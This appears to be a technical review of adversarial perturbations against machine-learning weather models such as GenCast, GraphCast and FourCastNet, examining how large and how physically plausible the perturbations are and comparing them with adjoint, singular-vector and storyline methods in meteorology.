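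A mean change of 0.05 standard deviations can describe very different perturbations. Every value could change by 0.05, or 1.7% of the values could change by the full three standard deviations and the rest not at all. The root-mean-square change would be 0.05 in the first case and 0.39 in the second. Maps for Hurricane Irene show relatively large, localised changes in wind and smaller, smoother ones in pressure and geopotential, so the actual perturbations lie somewhere between these extremes.

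Deng and colleagues also compared the range of the altered values with the range in GraphCast's ordinary inputs and in the weather that followed for 285 cyclones. Wind and pressure stayed inside the ordinary range, but they write that geopotential slightly exceeded it. When their figures are divided by the acceleration of gravity to give heights, the highest altered value is about 430 metres above the ordinary maximum at 500 hPa and about 770 metres above it at 300 hPa. These excesses equal 27% and 36% of the full ordinary range. They expect that a tighter limit would reduce the excesses.

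Staying inside the range is weak evidence that a change is small, and WAAPO's range penalty is a loose restriction for the same reason. Lowering the pressure over a calm ocean from 1010 to 950 hPa would not widen the range, because 950 hPa is a normal value in the centre of a strong hurricane.

The researchers also used principal component analysis to measure how unusual the altered fields were. They identified the main patterns in ordinary inputs, then reconstructed each new input from those patterns. The average reconstruction error was 0.825 for unaltered inputs, 1.12 for Cyc-Attack and 165 for the baseline. The baseline's mean change was about nine times that of Cyc-Attack, but its reconstruction error was 147 times as large. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary inputs, the method flagged three of Cyc-Attack's ten altered inputs and all of the baseline's. By this measure, Cyc-Attack's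 perturbations are small for most storms, even though they include very large changes at individual points.

### Which perturbations are small

The attacks that change temperature near the ground can be compared directly. The GenCast figures assume a background error of 1 °C, and the others use FABLE's standard deviation.

| Perturbation | Typical change in two-metre temperature | Share of input values the attack may alter |
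|---|---|---|
| GenCast, just enough for extreme wind or heat | 0.03 to 0.04 °C | 100% |
| GenCast, largest budget | 0.05 to 0.07 °C | 100% |
| FABLE on retrained FourCastNet | 0.4 °C | 100% |
| Gradient sign on FourCastNet | 1 °C | 100% |
| WAAPO, South America | 12 °C | 0.3% |
| WAAPO, whole globe | 16 °C | 5% |

Only the GenCast perturbations are far smaller than the analysis error, at least on average over the globe. Adding the gradient-sign perturbation to an independent analysis error of 1 °C would raise the total error by about 40%, while adding the GenCast perturbation would raise it by at most 0.25%. The test by Zhang and colleagues is therefore not evidence that FourCastNet is sensitive to changes that are negligible compared with ordinary analysis error.

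WAAPO's perturbations alter few values and are small in total, but the change to each altered value is not small. The regional version changes only 0.3% of FourCastNet's input, so it is much closer to tampering with a few measurements than the GenCast attack is. However, it changes each affected temperature by at least 170 times as much as the GenCast attack does.

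## Physical plausibility and spatial scale

Researchers who attack weather models often call their perturbations physically plausible, but the phrase has at least four meanings. It can mean that the altered values stay within the range found in nature, or that the altered fields are smooth, with no jumps between neighbouring points. It can also mean that pressure, temperature and wind change together in roughly the proportions found in the large-scale atmosphere, which is called physical balance, or that the perturbation is spread over large and small features in the same way as real analysis errors. A perturbation that warmed all of Canada by 10 °C in January, tapering off gradually at the borders, would have the first two properties but would lack the third without matching changes to pressure and wind.

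Most published plausibility checks, such as WAAPO's penalties and the range comparison for the cyclone attack, cover only range, smoothness and size. Randomly shuffling the perturbation among the grid points would not change the result of the variance test that Imgrund and colleagues used for GenCast.

### Balance between pressure, temperature and wind

Hydrostatic balance means that the pressure at any height supports the weight of the air above. Because warm air expands, pressure falls more slowly on the way up through it than through cold air. Geostrophic balance holds between two horizontal forces. Air accelerates towards low pressure, the Earth's rotation deflects it, and away from the equator the two effects nearly cancel when the wind blows along the lines of equal pressure. On a surface of constant pressure, the speed of this wind is

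*g*/*f* × slope of the surface, with *f* = 2Ω sin(latitude),

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity and Ω is the Earth's rotation rate.

If two columns of air 1,000 km apart at 45°N have the same surface pressure, but one is 5 °C warmer between the 1000 and 500 hPa levels, the 500 hPa surface is 100 metres higher in the warmer column. This is because each degree adds about 20 metres to the layer's thickness. The resulting slope of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to a geostrophic wind of about 10 metres per second at 500 hPa. Adding the 5 °C to an analysis without the matching changes in height and wind creates an unbalanced state. The atmosphere would respond by emitting waves and settling into a new balance within hours.

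The real wind differs somewhat from the geostrophic wind. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), which scores learned models on physical consistency, divides the root-mean-square difference between the two winds by the root-mean-square wind. *Learning more physically realistic dynamics in machine-learning based weather forecasting* (2025) uses a similar ratio and finds that ERA5 winds are close to geostrophic at large scales. None of the attack studies reports such a ratio for its altered inputs.

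WAAPO is the easiest case to test because it changes only two-metre temperature. Arif and colleagues note that this temperature is correlated with surface pressure and 10-metre wind, and they present the attack's ability to work without changing those variables as a success. They also count changing few variables as a way to avoid notice, but it makes the attack more noticeable in terms of balance, because a real change in one variable brings changes in the others.

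The deeper the altered air is assumed to be, the more the perturbation violates balance. The regional version changes temperatures by roughly 12 °C. If only the lowest 100 metres warmed by that much, surface pressure should fall by about 0.5 hPa, which is within normal analysis error. If the warming extended up to 1.5 km, surface pressure should fall by about 7 hPa, and the wind around the region should change by several metres per second.

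FourCastNet's input also includes the temperature at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up, which WAAPO leaves unchanged. Air at the ground is often around 10 °C warmer than air at that height. If the difference exceeds about 15 °C, the lower air becomes buoyant and the layer overturns. Warming the air at the ground by another 12 °C would therefore usually produce a state that could not last. Cooling it by 12 °C is believable over land on a calm night, but hardly over the ocean, which makes up much of the rectangle. WAAPO's perturbation may be smooth and within range, but it is physically plausible only where it cools the air, and only in some of those places.

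The cyclone attack on GraphCast violates hydrostatic balance more clearly. Deng and colleagues changed the heights of the 500 and 300 hPa surfaces but not that of the 400 hPa surface between them, which GraphCast also takes as input. Raising the 500 hPa surface by 50 metres without moving the 400 hPa surface thins the layer between them as much as cooling its air by about 8 °C would. Their highest altered value at 500 hPa is about 430 metres above the ordinary maximum, which implies a cooling of more than 60 °C. Comparing adjacent levels shows that such a column is physically impossible, while checking each variable's range shows only that the height is unusual.

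The GenCast perturbations are harder to judge. Warming the layer in the example by 0.05 °C raises the 500 hPa surface by 1 metre and requires a wind change of 0.1 metres per second over 1,000 km. This is close to the limit for wind, so a balanced perturbation would nearly fit within the budget. But the limits apply to each variable separately, and the loss does not reward balance. Height and wind are also harder to keep in balance in finer patterns. If the surface rose and fell by the same 1 metre over 100 km, balance would require a wind change of 1 metre per second, well above the typical change allowed.

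### The spectrum of a weather map

A spatial power spectrum shows how much of a map's variation comes from features of each size. The calculation splits the map into waves that fit around the globe a whole number of times, called the wavenumber, and adds up the squared strength of the waves at each wavenumber. Wavenumber 10 has a wavelength of about 4,000 km, typical of large weather systems, and wavenumber 100 has one of about 400 km. In real weather, the long waves account for most of the variation. *MAUSAM* (2025), an evaluation of learned models during the South Asian monsoon, reports that wind energy falls with wavenumber at a rate between the inverse square and the inverse cube, so halving the wavelength reduces the energy to between a quarter and an eighth of its value.

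The spectrum of an adversarial perturbation should be compared with the spectrum of analysis errors, which differs from that of the weather itself. One proxy for these errors is the difference between two good analyses of the same moment. In *HealDA*, Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) report that ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis differ by about 25 m²/s² in geopotential at 500 hPa, or 2.5 metres of height. They expect this to understate the true error because the two analyses share observations and much of their method.

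An attacker who wanted to imitate real errors would also need a different mixture of spatial scales for each variable. In *Development of an offline and online hybrid model* (2024), a study of ECMWF's analyses at very coarse resolution, the corrections that assimilation made had finer structure for the rotation and spreading of the wind than for the other variables.

A matching spectrum is necessary for realism but not sufficient, as *WeatherBench 2* (2023) points out for forecasts. The spectrum records how strong each wave is but not where its crests are. Shifting each wave by a different random distance would leave the spectrum unchanged but would turn a map of cyclones and fronts into shapeless blotches.

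### FABLE's larger changes at fine scales

Deng and colleagues designed their FABLE attack around spatial scale. The attack uses a wavelet transform, which separates averages from contrasts. The simplest version, the Haar wavelet, stores two neighbouring temperatures of 20 and 22 °C as their sum and difference, each divided by √2, which gives 29.7 and −1.4. Increasing the first number by 1 raises both temperatures by 0.7 °C. Increasing the second by 1 raises the 20 °C value and lowers the 22 °C value by 0.7 °C each, so their average stays the same.

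FABLE applies this across time, latitude and longitude. Each block of two times by two latitudes by two longitudes becomes one average and seven contrasts. FABLE then uses the Adam optimizer to search for changes to these eight numbers, with a penalty on changing them. The penalty weight is 0.8 for contrasts in one dimension, 0.5 for contrasts in two and 0.2 for the contrast in all three, so the finest pattern can change with the least penalty. No value may change by more than 2.5 standard deviations.

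The paper is unclear about whether the block averages could change. The penalty omits them and the pseudocode updates them, which implies that they could, but the discussion of running time describes them as excluded from the perturbation. A test of the penalty's strength suggests that they stayed fixed. When Deng and colleagues made the penalty a thousand times stronger, the input hardly changed and the error at the target rose to 2.05, about the same as with random noise. If the averages had been free to change, the search could have reached the target by changing them.

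Neither kind of model in the experiments resembles an operational global system. The North American network, CLCRN, forecasts daily temperature or rainfall at 1,320 points from the previous 12 days. The retrained FourCastNet forecasts either temperature or solar radiation on a grid with points 5.625° apart, or about 625 km at the equator. The finest pattern this grid can represent has a wavelength of 1,250 km there, so "high frequency" refers to features as large as a big weather system. On the North American grid, "high frequency" refers to features of about 220 km and changes from one day to the next.

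Deng and colleagues use two measures of realism. The first, Moran's I, is high when nearby points have similar values. For each pair of points, it multiplies their departures from the map's average and weights the product by the inverse of the distance between them. The second is the correlation of each point's values with its earlier values. For both, they report how far the perturbation shifts the measure, so lower figures are better. The table compares FABLE with the ordinary Adam attack and gives errors as sums in standardised units.

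| Data (FABLE / Adam) | Error at target | Error elsewhere | Mean change to input | Shift in spatial correlation | Shift in temporal correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, North America | 0.37 / 0.36 | 1.3 / 2.4 | 0.0140 / 0.0149 | 0.062 / 0.046 | 0.029 / 0.035 |
| Rainfall, North America | 69.4 / 63.0 | 60.9 / 146.8 | 0.045 / 0.126 | 0.019 / 0.035 | 0.027 / 0.052 |
| Temperature, global | 3.05 / 0.63 | 21.6 / 14.5 | 0.0087 / 0.0207 | 0.0018 / 0.0019 | 0.029 / 0.074 |
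| Solar radiation, global | 3.87 / 1.52 | 34.1 / 40.4 | 0.0024 / 0.0050 | 0.0003 / 0.0004 | 0.022 / 0.021 |

FABLE changes the input less than Adam in all four tests and usually causes smaller errors outside the target area. For global temperature, however, Adam's errors are smaller both at the target and elsewhere, although the paper describes FABLE's errors elsewhere as consistently smaller. The errors at the target are still small. When the target covers nine cells at all twelve time steps, FABLE misses by an average of about 0.6 °C per value and Adam by 0.1 °C, while the intended shift in the forecast peaks at 9 to 10 °C.

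The solar test provides little information about weather. The values in the data average about 300 watts per square metre, which is consistent with sunlight at the top of the atmosphere. Anyone could calculate that sunlight from the date and location, and so detect a false value.

Deng and colleagues attribute FABLE's realism to its emphasis on fine scales, but its perturbations are also smaller, and a smaller perturbation of any shape disturbs correlations less. For global temperature, FABLE's mean change is 2.4 times smaller than Adam's and its shift in temporal correlation is 2.6 times smaller, so size alone could explain the improvement. The fairest comparison is North American temperature, where the two attacks change the input by nearly the same amount. There, FABLE preserves temporal correlation slightly better than Adam but spatial correlation worse.

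The realism of a perturbation also closely follows its size. With a penalty a hundred times stronger than in the main experiments, the mean change on the North American temperature data fell from 0.0135 to 0.0006, and the shift in spatial correlation fell from 0.064 to 0.0013. The error at the target rose only from 0.39 to 0.57. The choice of wavelet made much less difference than the strength of the penalty.

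The paper supports its strategy with two theorems about a one-dimensional series. The first assumes that the contrasts in the original series are smaller in total than the averages, which is true of most weather data, and that an attacker may change every number by up to the same limit. Under those conditions, the largest disturbance to the series' autocorrelation that an attacker can cause by changing the contrasts is no larger than the largest they can cause by changing the averages. The theorem covers only these worst cases, so the perturbations that a search finds may behave differently.

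According to the second theorem, if the change to the contrasts is no larger than the change to the averages, the altered series is at least as close to the original. This is nearly true by definition, because the Haar transform preserves the overall size of a change. Neither theorem covers the perturbation's effect on a forecast.

Neither measure of realism can detect a loss of balance between weather variables, because each model has only one. Adding 10 °C to every value would also leave both measures unchanged. Deng and colleagues name consistency between variables as a challenge for future work.

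### Blurred cyclones in Operational GraphCast

Froelich and Engelke attacked a model much closer to operational use, Operational GraphCast, at its full resolution of 0.25°. They presented the results as a poster at the European Geosciences Union's assembly in May 2026. Their aim was partly scientific, to generate realistic examples of intense tropical cyclones that never happened. The attacks controlled the cyclones' tracks effectively, but the gradients of temperature, wind and geopotential were unrealistic, and the forecasts were blurrier than usual.

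Learned models often blur their forecasts because training with a squared-error loss favours smooth ones. If a model forecasts a sharp storm 100 km from where it occurs, the loss penalises it twice, once for the storm in the wrong place and again for the missing storm in the right place. A weak, broad storm covering both places gets a better score. Froelich and Engelke repeated their attacks on a version of GraphCast that other researchers had fine-tuned with a different loss to keep fine detail. That version normally represents small features much better, but the cyclones in its attacked forecasts were also blurred.

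The blurring therefore probably has a cause beyond the model's ordinary smoothness. Froelich and Engelke connect it with the tendency of neural networks to respond more readily to broad patterns than to fine ones. Another possible explanation is that the surrounding large-scale wind largely determines where a cyclone goes, so a search that rewards only the track does not favour a sharp core. Adding a term for strong gradients to the loss should restore them if the loss is responsible, but may not if the network is.

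The abstract does not give any figures, the number of storms or the perturbation budget, and no full paper appears to have followed. The abstract is good evidence that someone can steer a cyclone in the full-resolution model, but it is too brief to show how large a perturbation this takes.

### Which scales do the work

*Forecast error growth* (2024) compared pairs of forecasts that started almost identically, and separated larger scales (wavenumbers up to 9) from smaller ones. Differences at the smaller scales grew faster but levelled off sooner. A fine-scale perturbation can therefore quickly change the details of a forecast, but it must affect larger scales before it can move a large weather system.

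Several results suggest that learned models respond mainly to broad patterns. Deng and colleagues tried five sets of penalty weights on forecasts for ten American cities. The set that most favoured fine changes gave the smallest and most realistic perturbations but was less accurate at the target. Gupta and colleagues started several learned models from analyses that a neural network made directly from observations. These forecasts lost less than a day of useful lead time compared with forecasts started from ERA5, and they traced the loss mainly to errors at the largest scales of the initial conditions.

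Vonich and Hakim also found broad, coherent patterns when they took the changes that most improved GraphCast's forecast on each of 732 dates and averaged them. But averaging removes any detail that differs from one date to the next, and their one-degree model represents no features smaller than large weather systems, so fine detail may still play a role.

Winkler and Denhard (2025), in *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, searched for the disturbances that grow fastest in the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather. They began with random noise, ran the model from both the original and the disturbed state, and used the differences between the forecasts to build the next disturbance. After repeated runs, the noise became organised patterns tied to the weather of the day. Pangu-Weather's greatest sensitivities therefore include patterns that a meteorologist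 would recognise, though they may also include rough ones.

These results are less informative about a two-day forecast of extreme rain in one city, where local moisture and wind may matter more than the large-scale flow. Nobody has published the spectrum of the GenCast perturbations. Since Imgrund and colleagues have released their code, other researchers could remove first the fine scales and then, in a separate test, only the broad scales from a perturbation, rerunning GenCast each time to see how much of the false storm remained.

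### What assimilation would filter out

The scale of a perturbation also determines whether it could come from falsified observations. Assimilation treats the errors of the short-range forecast as similar at neighbouring points, so it tends to spread a correction over a wide area and to discount sharp contrasts between nearby observations.

Suppose the background errors at two grid points have a standard deviation of 1 °C and a correlation of 0.9, and each point has a station whose independent errors have a standard deviation of 2 °C. If both stations report 1 °C too much, the analysis rises by 0.32 °C at both points. If one reports 1 °C too much and the other 1 °C too little, the analysis changes by only 0.024 °C at each point, in opposite directions. Falsifying both reports in the same direction therefore has about 13 times the effect. To create a contrast of ±0.07 °C in the analysis, the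 reports would have to be wrong by about 3 °C in opposite directions, and quality control might reject them.

FABLE's bias toward fine scales would be a disadvantage for an attacker who could alter only observations. Data assimilation would probably remove much of such a pattern on the North American grid, but much more would survive on the global grid, where the finest waves are 1,250 km long.

Assimilation also spreads corrections across variables. It uses the statistical links between their errors, including physical balance, so a falsified pressure reading also changes the wind. An attacker working through assimilation would therefore struggle to change a single variable, as WAAPO does, or to raise the 500 hPa surface without moving the 400 hPa surface. The perturbation that got through would be weaker and smoother than the attacker's original pattern, but also better balanced and so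 harder to recognise as false. The published attacks skip assimilation, so they do not show whether perturbations that can pass through it are still effective.

Newer assimilation methods may filter less. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes a learned system whose analyses have a share of variation at wavenumbers of 100 and above that is 1.0 to 1.6 times ERA5's. The system therefore does not oversmooth its analyses, but it might still remove a false fine-scale signal, because the network may have learned to add realistic detail that the observations do not contain. Testing this would require altering the observations and comparing the resulting analyses. Gupta and colleagues' system takes no gridded short-range forecast as input, so any filtering depends on what the network learned from ERA5.

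### Plausible inputs and plausible forecasts

The initial condition and the forecast can differ in physical plausibility. The attack on GenCast's forecast of the European heat wave made only small changes to the input, but the resulting forecast was far too cold for summer. The cyclone attack on GraphCast can start from a physically impossible column of air and produce a storm track that looks ordinary on a map.

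When an attacker changes only the input, the model limits what the false forecast can look like. Because it has learned from real weather, it tends to move related variables together. In GenCast's forecast of Hurricane Katrina, for example, the storm's low pressure moved with its wind. The model also prevents some false forecasts. Deng and colleagues tested five targets for Hurricane Zeta of 2020. They could remove the storm from GraphCast's forecast or move its track by an average of 180 or 240 km. With a target 480 km away, the storm started along the false path and then left it. At 755 km, the original storm disappeared and no new one formed. They suggest that no permitted change to the two input states may be able to produce such a forecast, although someone could create it by editing the output directly.

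Ordinary forecasts from learned models are not fully realistic either, so a false forecast can be somewhat unrealistic without standing out. *Learning more physically realistic dynamics in machine-learning based weather forecasting* reports that one learned model, without any attack, drifted into persistent easterly winds after 15 days in a region where they are physically implausible. *MAUSAM* found that GenCast's forecasts match ERA5's spectrum closely at all scales, while most other learned models have too little fine detail. A blurred false cyclone would therefore stand out more in a GenCast forecast than in one from a model that also blurs real cyclones.

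## Optimised initial conditions in weather science

Decades before anyone attacked a learned weather model, meteorologists computed small changes to initial conditions that would badly degrade a forecast. They wanted to know how far a forecast could go wrong and which errors in the analysis mattered most. Learned models have since reduced the computation required, making new uses practical, such as exploring extreme heat waves and looking for ways to weaken storms.

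### The adjoint

A small change *x* to the initial condition changes the forecast by approximately *Mx*, where *M* is a matrix of derivatives. In the simplest case, the adjoint is the transpose *M*ᵀ, which converts a gradient with respect to the forecast into a gradient with respect to the initial condition.

For the first step of the toy atmosphere, starting from *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, *M* has rows (1, 3) and (2, 1), so *M*ᵀ has rows (1, 2) and (3, 1). The gradient of the final *b* with respect to the intermediate values was (2, 7), and multiplying it by *M*ᵀ gives (16, 13). Back-propagation produced the same gradient because it is an adjoint calculation.

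Errico (1997), in *What Is an Adjoint Model?*, uses the adjoint to find the smallest perturbation that changes a forecast by a chosen amount Δ. If all variables count equally and *g* is the gradient, the answer is

*x* = Δ · *g* / Σ*g*ᵢ².

Solving for a rise in the toy forecast from 14 to 15 gives *x* = (16, 13)/425, or about 0.038 in *a* and 0.031 in *b*. The actual forecast with this *x* is 15.02. An attacker trying to cause a bad forecast solves the same problem as a meteorologist checking whether a small analysis error could explain one.

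Errico tested the adjoint of a physics-based regional model on a storm that intensified rapidly in February 1982. The adjoint gave the gradient, with respect to initial humidity, of the average rotation of the air around the storm after 24 hours. In the lower atmosphere, over an area 2,000 km across, Errico raised the humidity by 1 gram per kilogram of air where the gradient was positive and lowered it by the same amount where it was negative. The rotation increased by 12%, compared with the 14% that the adjoint predicted. Raising the humidity at all of those points had a seventh of the effect. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this gradient-sign method for image classifiers 17 years later.

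### Singular vectors in ensemble forecasting

The adjoint gives the sensitivity of one chosen quantity. Singular vectors are the perturbations that grow most overall. The leading one, as defined in ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), is the *x* that maximises

(*Mx*)ᵀ*E*(*Mx*) / *x*ᵀ*Dx*.

The matrices *D* and *E* determine how to measure the perturbation's initial and final sizes, respectively. The solution satisfies *M*ᵀ*EMx* = λ*Dx*, and the perturbation grows by a factor of √λ. Each further singular vector grows the most among perturbations at right angles to the earlier ones.

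If both variables in the toy atmosphere count equally, *M*ᵀ*M* has rows (5, 5) and (5, 10), and its larger eigenvalue is 13.09. The leading singular vector is (0.53, 0.85). One forecast step makes it √13.09, or 3.62, times as long, which is the most any small perturbation can grow. The other singular vector, (0.85, −0.53), grows by a factor of only 1.38.

The result depends heavily on *D*. If the analysis of *b* is ten times as accurate as that of *a*, a change in *b* should count ten times as much, or a hundred times when squared. With this *D*, the leading singular vector changes *a* about a hundred times as much as *b*, although the model is the same. Ideally, *D* represents the analysis error, which ECMWF approximates with the energy of the changes in wind, temperature and pressure.

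Edward Lorenz introduced singular vectors to the study of forecast errors, and Brian Farrell popularised them in the late 1980s, according to *An optimisation approach for analysing nonlinear stability with transition to turbulence* (2014). ECMWF and the US weather service both began running operational ensembles in 1992. The US service used bred vectors, the perturbations that have grown fastest in the recent past, whereas ECMWF used singular vectors, which will grow fastest in the near future. *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (2018) describes how singular vectors start at small scales and develop within two days into balanced patterns the size of weather systems.

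ECMWF deliberately includes fast-growing perturbations in its ensemble because the ensemble has only about 50 members, while the model's state has about a billion values. Random perturbations could miss the few directions in which errors grow quickly. The members would then stay close together, and forecasters would have too much confidence in the forecast.

ECMWF computes the 50 leading singular vectors for each hemisphere outside the tropics, optimised for growth over 48 hours, and five more for each of several regions around tropical cyclones. It combines them with random weights and scales the result to the estimated analysis error. Since 2010, it has added these perturbations to others produced by repeating the assimilation with slightly altered observations. The repeated assimilations represent errors that have already grown, while the singular vectors represent errors likely to dominate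 the forecast from about the second day. The singular-vector method did not change in the May 2026 upgrade, according to ECMWF's *Improving mesoscale aspects in the ensemble forecast initial conditions*.

### Conditional nonlinear optimal perturbations

Singular vectors rely on a linear approximation, which fails for large perturbations and long lead times. In 2003, Mu Mu and colleagues proposed using the full forecast model *F* instead. A conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation is the *x* that maximises

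‖*F*(*X* + *x*) − *F*(*X*)‖ subject to ‖*x*‖ ≤ δ,

where *X* is the original initial condition and δ is the perturbation budget. This is the same problem as an untargeted attack.

In the toy atmosphere, raising both variables by 0.2 adds 6.6 to the two-step forecast, but lowering them by the same amount subtracts only 5.1. The linear version misses this asymmetry because a singular vector and its opposite are equally good solutions to it. The nonlinear search would return the perturbation that raises both variables.

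With physics-based models, researchers usually limited the calculation for tropical cyclones to forecasts of less than 48 hours because it required so much computation. In *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026) extended it to five days by back-propagating through FuXi, a learned model from Shanghai. They maximised the energy of the forecast change in a 10° box around the storm's expected position, whereas Deng and colleagues trained a network to imitate a storm tracker.

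The search took 200 steps and could change only wind and temperature above the lowest layers of the atmosphere. At each step, the program removed features smaller than about 200 km from the gradient. The perturbation's energy was limited to 0.4 m²/s², close to the estimated analysis error. This limit allows a typical change of 0.9 metres per second if all the energy goes into wind, or just under 0.5 °C if it all goes into temperature.

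For Typhoon Chanthu of 2021, the perturbation moved the storm's forecast position by more than 1,400 km after five days. A perturbation with a quarter of the energy, and therefore half the amplitude, moved it by less than 400 km. The researchers then added the original perturbation to the initial condition of WRF, a physics-based regional model, and the track again moved by more than 1,400 km. Across 12 typhoons, the computed perturbations grew more than both random perturbations and typical forecast errors in both models. None of the attack studies described so far includes a test in a physics-based model.

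Researchers also use these perturbations to build ensembles. *A Synergistic Approach* (2026) uses a learned model's gradients to compute a set of mutually orthogonal perturbations for tropical cyclone forecasts.

### Key analysis errors

In the 1990s, ECMWF researchers used the optimisation to reduce forecast error rather than increase it. Rabier, Klinker and colleagues (1996), in *Sensitivity of forecast errors to initial conditions*, measured the error of a two-day forecast afterwards, then used the adjoint to find a small change to the initial condition that would have reduced it. Such changes often improved the forecast for later days too. Klinker and colleagues (1998), in *Estimation of Key Analysis Errors Using the Adjoint Technique*, repeated the step a few times and called the result "key analysis errors", because they took it to estimate the part of the analysis error that had spoiled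 the forecast.

Some of the corrections had large effects. In a case from January 2002, a change of 1.2 °C over Japan corrected a forecast error of up to 12 °C east of Japan two days later. Isaksen, Fisher and Andersson (2004), in *The structure and realism of sensitivity perturbations and their interpretation*, tested whether such changes brought the analysis closer to the true atmosphere. They computed corrections every day for two months, ran forecasts from the corrected analyses and compared them with measurements from aircraft, balloons, ground stations, ships and satellites.

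For about the first 12 hours, the corrected forecasts were further from the measurements than the original ones, but after that they were closer. Isaksen and colleagues also computed the corrections with three different choices of *D*. Two gave broad patterns and the third gave much finer ones, sometimes with the opposite sign in the same place, yet all three improved the forecasts for days two to seven by similar amounts. The researchers concluded that the detailed patterns were not real analysis errors.

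A better forecast isn't enough to identify the error in the initial condition. In the toy atmosphere, adding about 0.06 to *a* or 0.08 to *b* raises the final forecast by roughly 1, so a forecast that was too low by 1 could have come from an error in either variable. The search may also change the initial condition to compensate for faults in the model. For both reasons, the corrections that Vonich and Hakim computed for GraphCast may not match the real errors in its initial conditions.

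This finding led ECMWF to abandon research on an assimilation method that relied on singular vectors to describe the errors in detail. It kept singular vectors in the ensemble, where the exact starting pattern matters less than whether the perturbations grow into realistic forecast errors.

### A hotter heat wave

In climate research, a storyline is a physically consistent account of how an extreme event might unfold. Researchers can construct one by running a large ensemble and picking the most extreme member. In *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models*, Whittaker and Di Luca (2025) instead searched directly for an extreme storyline. They started from the June 2021 heat wave in the Pacific Northwest, when the Canadian village of Lytton reached 49.6 °C.

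They used NeuralGCM, a Google model that solves the equations of atmospheric motion numerically and uses a neural network for processes such as cloud formation. The model ran for 11 days from 21 June, eight days before the heat peaked. The loss was

β*T*ref/*T* + Σλᵢ(Δ*x*ᵢ/*x*ref,ᵢ)².

Here *T* is the average temperature near the ground in the region over the last five days, *T*ref is a fixed reference temperature, and Δ*x*ᵢ is the change to each input, divided by a typical value. The first term falls as the heat wave intensifies, and the second penalises large perturbations. The search used no target temperature, like the GenCast attack, and it used Adam, like many of the attacks.

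The forecast temperature peaked at 37.0 °C after 50 steps of the search and 38.9 °C after 75. The heat wave's intensity, measured as the average excess over the local 99th percentile, exceeded that of the most extreme member of a 75-member ensemble by up to 3.7 °C. The perturbation strengthened the high-pressure system over the region and amplified the large-scale waves around the hemisphere, both of which accompany real heat waves. Wind, humidity and pressure in the region stayed within the ensemble's range. A repeat of the search on a grid twice as fine also produced temperatures higher than the ensemble's.

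The size of the perturbation is harder to judge. The largest changes were about 5 °C and 8 metres per second, well above typical analysis errors, though they may have been confined to a few points. Whittaker and Di Luca compare them with 7.6 °C and 12.7 metres per second in the ensemble, but that ensemble came from random changes inside the model, not from estimates of analysis error. They also count 50 search steps as a third less computation than 75 forecasts, although each step needs a backward pass as well as a forecast.

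The researchers did not run the altered initial conditions in a conventional physics-based model, but they recommend doing so as the next test. Larger search steps sometimes made the hybrid model's simulation fail. These failures provide a safeguard that a purely learned model may lack, because a neural network can return a forecast even for an impossible initial condition.

### Weakening rain and storms

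Attempts to weaken storms began long before learned models. In September 1961, an aircraft dropped eight canisters of silver iodide into the eyewall of Hurricane Esther, according to *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025), but two decades of further research produced no robust evidence that seeding worked. Later researchers instead studied where a small change would have the largest effect. *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control* (2024) used the sensitivities of a physics-based model to find changes to the initial conditions that would produce a chosen distribution of rain in an idealised storm.

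Ueyama and colleagues, whose steering method reduced extreme rain in GenCast's forecasts, contrast their perturbations with adversarial ones, which they describe as exploiting flaws in the model. Like Imgrund and colleagues' attack, the steering method minimises the rain in a box, and it takes its shortened chain of network calls from that attack. Unlike the attack, steering is followed by further stages of noise removal, which can make the altered state more realistic.

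The attack made its largest changes to temperature and wind in the upper atmosphere, while steering concentrated its changes in the lower and middle levels, where heavy rain mainly forms. The researchers also scored how well the pattern of extreme rain outside the box matched the original forecast, with 1 as a perfect match. Steering scored at least 0.96, and the attack scored between 0.47 and 0.58.

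These results favour steering, but the comparison is uneven. The steered perturbations were smaller than the attack's at every strength tested, so some of their realism may come from their smaller size. A fairer test would reduce the attack's budget until both methods removed the same amount of rain. Steering also has an advantage in the test of GenCast's internal activations, because it works through the process that produces those activations.

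The study also helps to estimate the size of the original attack. Ueyama and colleagues set the attack's limit at 0.07 in "normalized units", following Imgrund and colleagues' program. If the unit is the background error, this agrees with the estimate of 0.071 from the detection rates. If it is the ordinary standard deviation of each variable, typical changes in two-metre temperature could be around 1.5 °C, and the attack would be much less subtle than its description implies.

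In *Instability-Aware Perturbations of Extreme Events in an AI Weather Foundation Model*, Liu, Huang and Lall (2026) used sensitivity only to choose where to perturb Aurora, a learned model from Microsoft. They chose the locations using finite-time Lyapunov exponents, which measure how quickly nearby starting states move apart. The exponent is the natural logarithm of the growth in their separation, divided by the elapsed time. A 3.62-fold growth in one step of the toy atmosphere corresponds to an exponent of 1.29 per step.

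The researchers added heat to the lower and middle atmosphere at the chosen locations, imitating the heat released when cloud seeding makes water vapour condense. In one case study, this changed the transport of moisture downstream, weakened the storm's peak intensity at landfall and slowed the accumulation of rain. The conference abstract gives no figures for these effects or the heat added, so it does not show whether seeding could supply enough heat. Still, basing the perturbation on a known process restricts it far more than limiting its size does.

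### The difference between a storyline and an attack

The table compares the scientific studies with two attacks.

| Study | Aim of the perturbation | Main restriction | Check on realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaksen and colleagues | Smaller error after two days | Three measures of initial size | Comparison with observations |
| Pu and colleagues | Largest change near a typhoon | Energy close to analysis error | Physics-based model |
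| Whittaker and Di Luca | More intense heat | Penalty on size | Circulation and ensemble range |
| Ueyama and colleagues | Less rain | Steering, only wind and temperature | Height of changes, activations, GraphCast |
| Liu and colleagues | Weaker storm | Heating that imitates condensation | Effect on moisture transport |
| Imgrund and colleagues | False or hidden extreme | Standard deviation of each variable | Test of total variance |
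| Deng and colleagues | False cyclone track | Three standard deviations per value | Range and main patterns |

You cannot tell from the loss whether a perturbation is an attack. Whittaker and Di Luca reward higher temperatures, as Imgrund and colleagues did to create false heat, and changing the sign of Ueyama and colleagues' loss would turn their method into a search for more rain. Size is not a reliable sign either. Pu and colleagues allowed changes close to the analysis error to learn what errors of that size could do. If the GenCast attack's unit is the background error, its changes are much smaller than theirs.

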